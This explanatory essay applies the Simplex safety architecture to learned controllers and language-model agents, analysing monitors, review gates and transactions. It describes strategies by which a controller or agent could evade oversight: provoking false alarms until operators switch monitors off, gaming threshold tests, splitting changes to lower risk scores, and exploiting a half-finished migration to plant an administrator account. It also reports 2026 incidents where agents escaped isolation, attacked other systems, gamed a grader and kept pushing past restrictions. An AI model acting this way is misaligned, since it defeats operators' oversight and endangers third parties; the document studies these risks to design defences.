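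The operator's mistake in this example was to rely on the \$500 estimate, which assumed a controller that rarely met a real hazard. When the controller drives to the line nine times a day, the monitor is worth far more, because any of those approaches might end in a crash without it. But a provoked takeover may look just like a false alarm from the control room, because nothing bad happens afterwards. Once the monitor is off, the controller can stay away from the line for a while. The interruptions stop and there is no accident, so switching the monitor off seems to have been the right decision.

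Neither the two accidents nor the attacks at Natanz and in Saudi Arabia are documented cases of deliberate provocation. Stuxnet's developers tried to avoid attention, and Triton's shutdowns were apparently accidental. The evidence supports the two halves of the mechanism separately. People do switch off monitors that bother them, and controllers can trigger takeovers very often, as the spacecraft-docking agents did when training didn't penalise takeovers.

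### Countermeasures

The operator can respond sensibly to a provoked takeover only if someone can identify it. The decision module should therefore record the plant's state, the proposed command and the reason for the takeover each time one occurs. Engineers can then simulate the same situation with a reference controller, such as the previous version of the software. If the reference controller would have stayed well inside the safe region, the advanced controller probably caused the takeover.

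The number of takeovers alone may reveal that the controller is causing them deliberately. If nuisance triggers average two a day and occur independently, chance would produce 11 or more on fewer than one day in 100,000. A controller could avoid an obvious jump by adding takeovers gradually over months, so engineers should compare its count with a fixed baseline rather than last month's count. It could also approach the edge of the safe region only in heavy traffic or bad weather, when a takeover seems natural. The takeover record has to be part of the trusted base, because a controller that could edit it could make deliberate takeovers look like sensor faults.

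Once engineers know which takeovers the advanced controller provoked, they can charge the cost of those takeovers to its supplier. In the model, the supplier would pay \$450 a day for the nine provoked takeovers, while the operator would pay \$100 for the other two and keep the monitor. This gives the supplier a reason to fix the controller, but also a reason to press for a looser threshold. The charge gives the deployed controller itself no incentive to change. An override penalty in training can affect its behaviour directly, but a controller that plans ahead might accept some penalties now to get the monitor switched off later.

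The operator could also take the controller out of service after repeated triggers. If three provoked takeovers suspend it for the rest of the day, there are at most five interruptions, which cost \$250, and the monitor is still worth keeping. This limit should count only takeovers that the controller caused. At 14.4 nuisance triggers a day, a limit that counted everything would suspend an honest controller in less than two hours. Suspension also gives the owner a new reason to switch the monitor off if the safety controller can keep the plant safe but can't do useful work, as happened with the helicopter under repeated attack. It is better to have an older advanced controller ready to take over, which is easy to arrange in a system built for safe upgrades.

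Another option is to give control of the thresholds to people who aren't affected by the interruptions. After Tempe, Uber made its operational safety team independent of the development and testing teams. This should help when the people who set the threshold would otherwise ignore harm to others. But an outside standard set the Alaskan pilots' warning threshold, and when it didn't suit their flying, they could only put up with the alerts or switch them off. An independent authority therefore needs to track nuisance triggers and how often people switch the monitor off, and to correct a bad threshold quickly.

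Graded responses reduce the cost of each false alarm. If a typical trigger caused only gentle braking and cost \$5 instead of \$50, the operator in the model would tolerate up to 100 a day. Uber's software could have responded this way while its classification was uncertain. It first classified the woman as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. If the car had started braking then at 3 m/s², it would have reached her at about 22 mph instead of 39, and about 0.7 seconds later, which might have given her time to get clear. The mild response has to come before the full takeover, not replace it, because the plant may still need the safety controller's full response at the edge of the recoverable region. A strategic controller could still provoke the mild response repeatedly, but it would need many more false alarms to make the monitor seem worthless.

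### Why there should still be an off switch

A monitor can itself cause harm. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many followed sudden braking, but so many rear-end collisions might have made Uber worry about braking hard for no reason. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable from a technical point of view. Floatplane pilots also have good reason to silence terrain warnings when they land on water, and any operator needs a way to stop a monitor with a broken sensor.

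After the Togiak crash in Alaska, the NTSB recommended changing the standard so that alerts wouldn't stay inhibited indefinitely if the pilot forgot to restore them. A time limit on the inhibit switch works well for an occasional landing, but not for constant nuisance alerts. If the switch had reset every ten minutes on the Hageland aircraft that crashed in 2013, its crews would have had to press it more than 55,000 times to keep the alerts off for as long as they did. They might well have looked for a way to disable the system permanently.

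An automated plant needs more than a time limit. The system should keep the switch out of the advanced controller's reach and record who used it and why. Switching off the monitor should also take the advanced controller out of service, leaving the plant shut down or under an older controller that people trust to run without that monitor. The owner could then stop the interruptions at any time, but an advanced controller that provoked them would lose control of the plant instead of getting rid of its monitor.

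## Language-model agents as the advanced controller

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. Some of these agents can now change databases and cloud settings, where one wrong command can do lasting damage. Several proposals from 2026 put a Simplex-style check between the agent and the systems it changes. The Simplex proof allows any advanced controller, including a language model, but the rest of the architecture is harder to apply to these agents.

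### Two proposals from 2026

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for cars, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and suited to many tasks. It adopts the whole Simplex layout, with a learned controller as the advanced controller. The learned controller may control the plant only while the monitored conditions hold. Foundation models may also propose safety rules and monitors during design, but an independent checker must accept them, so the models stay outside the trusted base.

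The agenda reports no new experiments. It cites earlier work that verified a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the car, which is possible because cars obey known physics. The weak point is the step from sensor data to the list of objects and relations that the monitor checks. If that list omits a pedestrian, the monitor can correctly check a scene that doesn't match the real one. Zheng and colleagues also want to use tests to set some of the monitor's thresholds, though they acknowledge that such thresholds aren't formal guarantees. A strategic controller could behave well during those tests and cause the thresholds to be set too loosely.

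*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the idea to software. An agent that wants to change cloud infrastructure submits a structured proposal with a record of the evidence behind it. A panel of two, four or seven language models reviews the proposal, and riskier changes get more reviewers. The reviewers have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto. They can't change anything themselves. A separate gate carries out the change only if it can verify the panel's signed votes, and an approval expires once the system's state has changed.

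He and Yu tested this on 500 synthetic scenarios. The table gives results for the scenarios they held back from calibration, each run five times.

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using varied models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The varied panel's 0.3 per cent is about two approvals in 600 trials. The figure rose to 8.4 per cent in a simulation where the reviewers' errors were fully correlated. The scenarios came from templates, not from an agent searching for changes that would fool the panel. The headline figures also exclude the ambiguous scenarios, in which the panel lacked evidence it needed, and a strategic agent might well prefer those.

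He and Yu prove that no change can get past the gate without the required votes, provided that the gate and its keys are secure. They describe the assurance that an approved change is safe as "probabilistic", and it is estimated from tests.

### Mapping the parts

| Part of Simplex | Braking car | Agent that manages databases |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The car on its road | Databases, servers, permissions and everything connected to them |
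| State | Distance and speed | Stored data, settings, unfinished jobs and information already sent out |
| Recoverable region | Enough room to brake | States from which a tested procedure can restore data and service |
| Safety controller | Full braking | Refusing the change, undoing it or restoring a backup |
| Decision module | A check on distance and speed | A gate that checks each change before it takes effect |

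Every part has a counterpart, but three things that the car's designers could rely on are missing.

The first is a reliable model of consequences. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent has to free disk space and finds a backup folder named "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still in progress and deletes them, although they are the only copies from which the database could be restored. The same command would be harmless if another copy existed, so the gate can't judge it from its text alone. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that an agent's possible failures are open-ended and that designers can't list them in advance. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls applying Simplex to these agents "non-trivial" because their failures come from faulty reasoning and broken protocols.

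Poor evidence also limits how useful any gate can be. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a bound that applies directly to the backup example. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the largest acceptable probability of approving the deletion when no other copy exists. Let $\delta$ measure how well the gate's evidence distinguishes that case from the harmless one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The gate can then approve the harmless deletion with a probability of at most

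$$\bar\alpha + \delta.$$

If $\bar\alpha$ is 1 per cent and the evidence looks the same for harmful and harmless deletions, the gate must block at least 99 per cent of the harmless ones. A smarter judge can't improve on this without better evidence, which it might get by restoring the other copy on a test machine.

Language-model agents also lack a limit on how much can change in one step. The car could gain at most 0.3 m/s between checks, so a switching margin of a few metres was enough. A single agent command can delete a whole database, and no margin around the current state allows for that. Checking the state alone is therefore not enough, and the gate has to examine every command before it takes effect. Narrow permissions can impose a limit. For example, He and Yu's agents can propose only listed operations on named resources.

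Even then, small changes can add up to a large one. The scheme by He and Yu scores each proposal's risk separately, partly by the share of the infrastructure it affects. An agent could split one change to 100 servers into 100 changes to one server each, and each would get a lower score and perhaps a smaller panel. To catch this, the gate would need to keep a running total, like the wear counter for the centrifuges.

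The third is a fallback known to be safe. When He and Yu's gate rejects a proposal, it leaves the system's state unchanged. That is a good fallback when the proposal is a stray deletion, but not for every task.

### Stopping halfway through a migration

Suppose a shop closes its website overnight so that an agent can move ten million customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records in batches, deleting each batch from the old database once it is copied. After six million records, the gate rejects the next batch because something in it looks wrong. In the morning the website opens and reads only the new database, so four million customers can't log in. Stopping partway caused the harm, even though every earlier step was acceptable and neither database has changed since the refusal.

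To recover, someone has to finish the migration or reverse it, and both require more changes. A real safety controller for this plant would be a tested procedure for doing one or the other, plus the authority to run it. The right rule here comes from Black-Box Simplex, which begins a manoeuvre only when a complete recovery is already stored.

A strategic agent could exploit the halfway point by behaving perfectly for six million records and then putting an unwanted change, such as a new administrator account, into a batch that the shop needs before morning. The operators would have to either approve the change or open with at least a third of their customers locked out. If the gate had required a way back at every step, the agent would not have had this leverage.

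### Transactions as a recoverable region

Databases already have a way to undo changes. A *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and the database can undo them all until it commits the transaction.

Suppose the agent works inside a transaction and only the gate can commit. When the agent finishes, an ordinary program checks that every customer in the old database appears exactly once in the new one, with the same details. If the check passes, the gate commits. Otherwise the database restores the previous state. The database starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and each transaction either leads to another such state or changes nothing, so by the usual induction the committed state always satisfies the rules, whatever the agent writes. If the gate crashes, the database undoes the unfinished work, so safety doesn't depend on the gate responding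 in time.

A migration this large may be too slow for one transaction, because other programs might have to wait for it. The shop could instead keep the old database complete and up to date until the new one has passed the check. This takes more storage, but it lets the shop stop the migration safely at any point.

The guarantee covers only what the database can undo. If the agent emails customers or sends their details to someone else, restoring the database doesn't take the messages back. The gate can hold outgoing messages until it commits the changes, but then every route out of the system becomes part of the trusted base. The check also has to cover the harms that matter. For example, a check that only counts customers would not detect altered addresses.

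In He and Yu's scheme, irreversibility raises a proposal's risk score, which brings in more reviewers and a higher threshold for approval. A Simplex approach would instead make the change reversible first, for instance by moving deleted files to a protected area for 30 days. That seems a better use of effort wherever possible, since a mistaken approval then does much less harm.

### Can a learned judge be the decision module?

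Supporters of the analogy can point to fields where a trusted alternative already exists. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for engineering and operations, lets learned agents do the work, keeps validated tools such as solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms as the verified tier, and puts a rules engine between the two tiers. The transaction example is another such case. In both, the designers have restricted the problem enough that an ordinary program can check the result.

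The opposing view is that using a language model in the decision module means losing the proof. Wan and colleagues show where the proof fails. Suppose a judge has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving any given unsafe action. If its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing different unsafe actions has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one approved within ten attempts, and a 92 per cent chance within 50. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, since it only has to try again after each refusal.

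Their remedy is to work out the whole set of permitted actions beforehand and to bound the probability that this set contains any unsafe one. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is that bound at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the remaining risk in the fallback and the rest of the design, the probability of a violation is at most

$$\sum_t \bar\alpha_t + \eta$$

for every agent, including one that knows the true state and picks the worst action allowed. The agent must have no other route to the plant, and its own claims must not loosen the check. Classical Simplex is the special case in which the state is known and the switching rule is deterministic.

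He and Yu's 0.3 per cent is an average over a set of scenarios, so it is weaker than the 5 per cent in this example, which holds for each unsafe action. A strategic agent could look for the few proposals that the panel nearly always approves, and might then succeed on its first attempt. Hidden instructions in a proposal could also mislead several reviewers at once, and He and Yu accept that some of this risk remains.

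The two views are compatible if the learned judge can only refuse. Wan and colleagues note that intersecting a certified set with someone's suggestions can only shrink it, so an ordinary check can set the outer limit while a panel of models rejects some of what passes. Any proof for the outer limit still holds, as long as refusing is safe. This arrangement fits the recommendation by He and Yu to use fixed policies as the first line of defence. But in their tests those policies approved over a third of the unsafe changes, so the panel's judgement was the main protection against these harms. *ADMITBench* (2026), which uses the same separation to evaluate industrial advice from language models, states that it doesn't inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

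### The July 2026 incident

Language-model agents have already behaved strategically. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during internal security evaluations, agents got around the controls isolating them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published their own report on the same day, 26 August.

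The agents were reasoning about how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI says most already had the required answer through cheating but believed the grader would also check how they had found it. In many cases this belief kept them attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the answer. The grader made no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing. OpenAI also found that probing of the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. This fits the definition of a strategic controller, since training had selected behaviour partly for its effect on the grader.

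The incident is weaker evidence about other kinds of strategic behavior. OpenAI ran these models with reduced safeguards, and its account describes agents trying to get a better score, not provoking a takeover or waiting for a better moment to attack. The incident does support the concern about repeated attempts. OpenAI wrote in July that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying.

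### Pausing and its cost

OpenAI's fallback was to pause the agents. Pausing is usually safe during training, because no customer depends on the next step and the work can continue later. But it can't undo an intrusion, so it has to come early. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Returning control was also difficult. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the known weakness, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. In Simplex terms, OpenAI switched back to the same advanced controller before anyone had established that the plant was back in its recoverable region.

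OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a slower return after the attack. The company stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared the runs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It reports "great cost and delays" and estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to about 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. As in earlier cases, such burdens create pressure to loosen the monitor.

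Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Pausing when in doubt is the right default. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after its monitors detect the activity, so agents could run for up to an hour after detection. Simplex would require proof that the agents can't do anything irreversible in that time.

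A second pause followed in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new offline environments. OpenAI tested them by having its strongest models try to escape, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the models found before resuming training.

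Tests like these are useful, but they can't show that no route remains, and a strategic model might not report every flaw it found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year found several weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.
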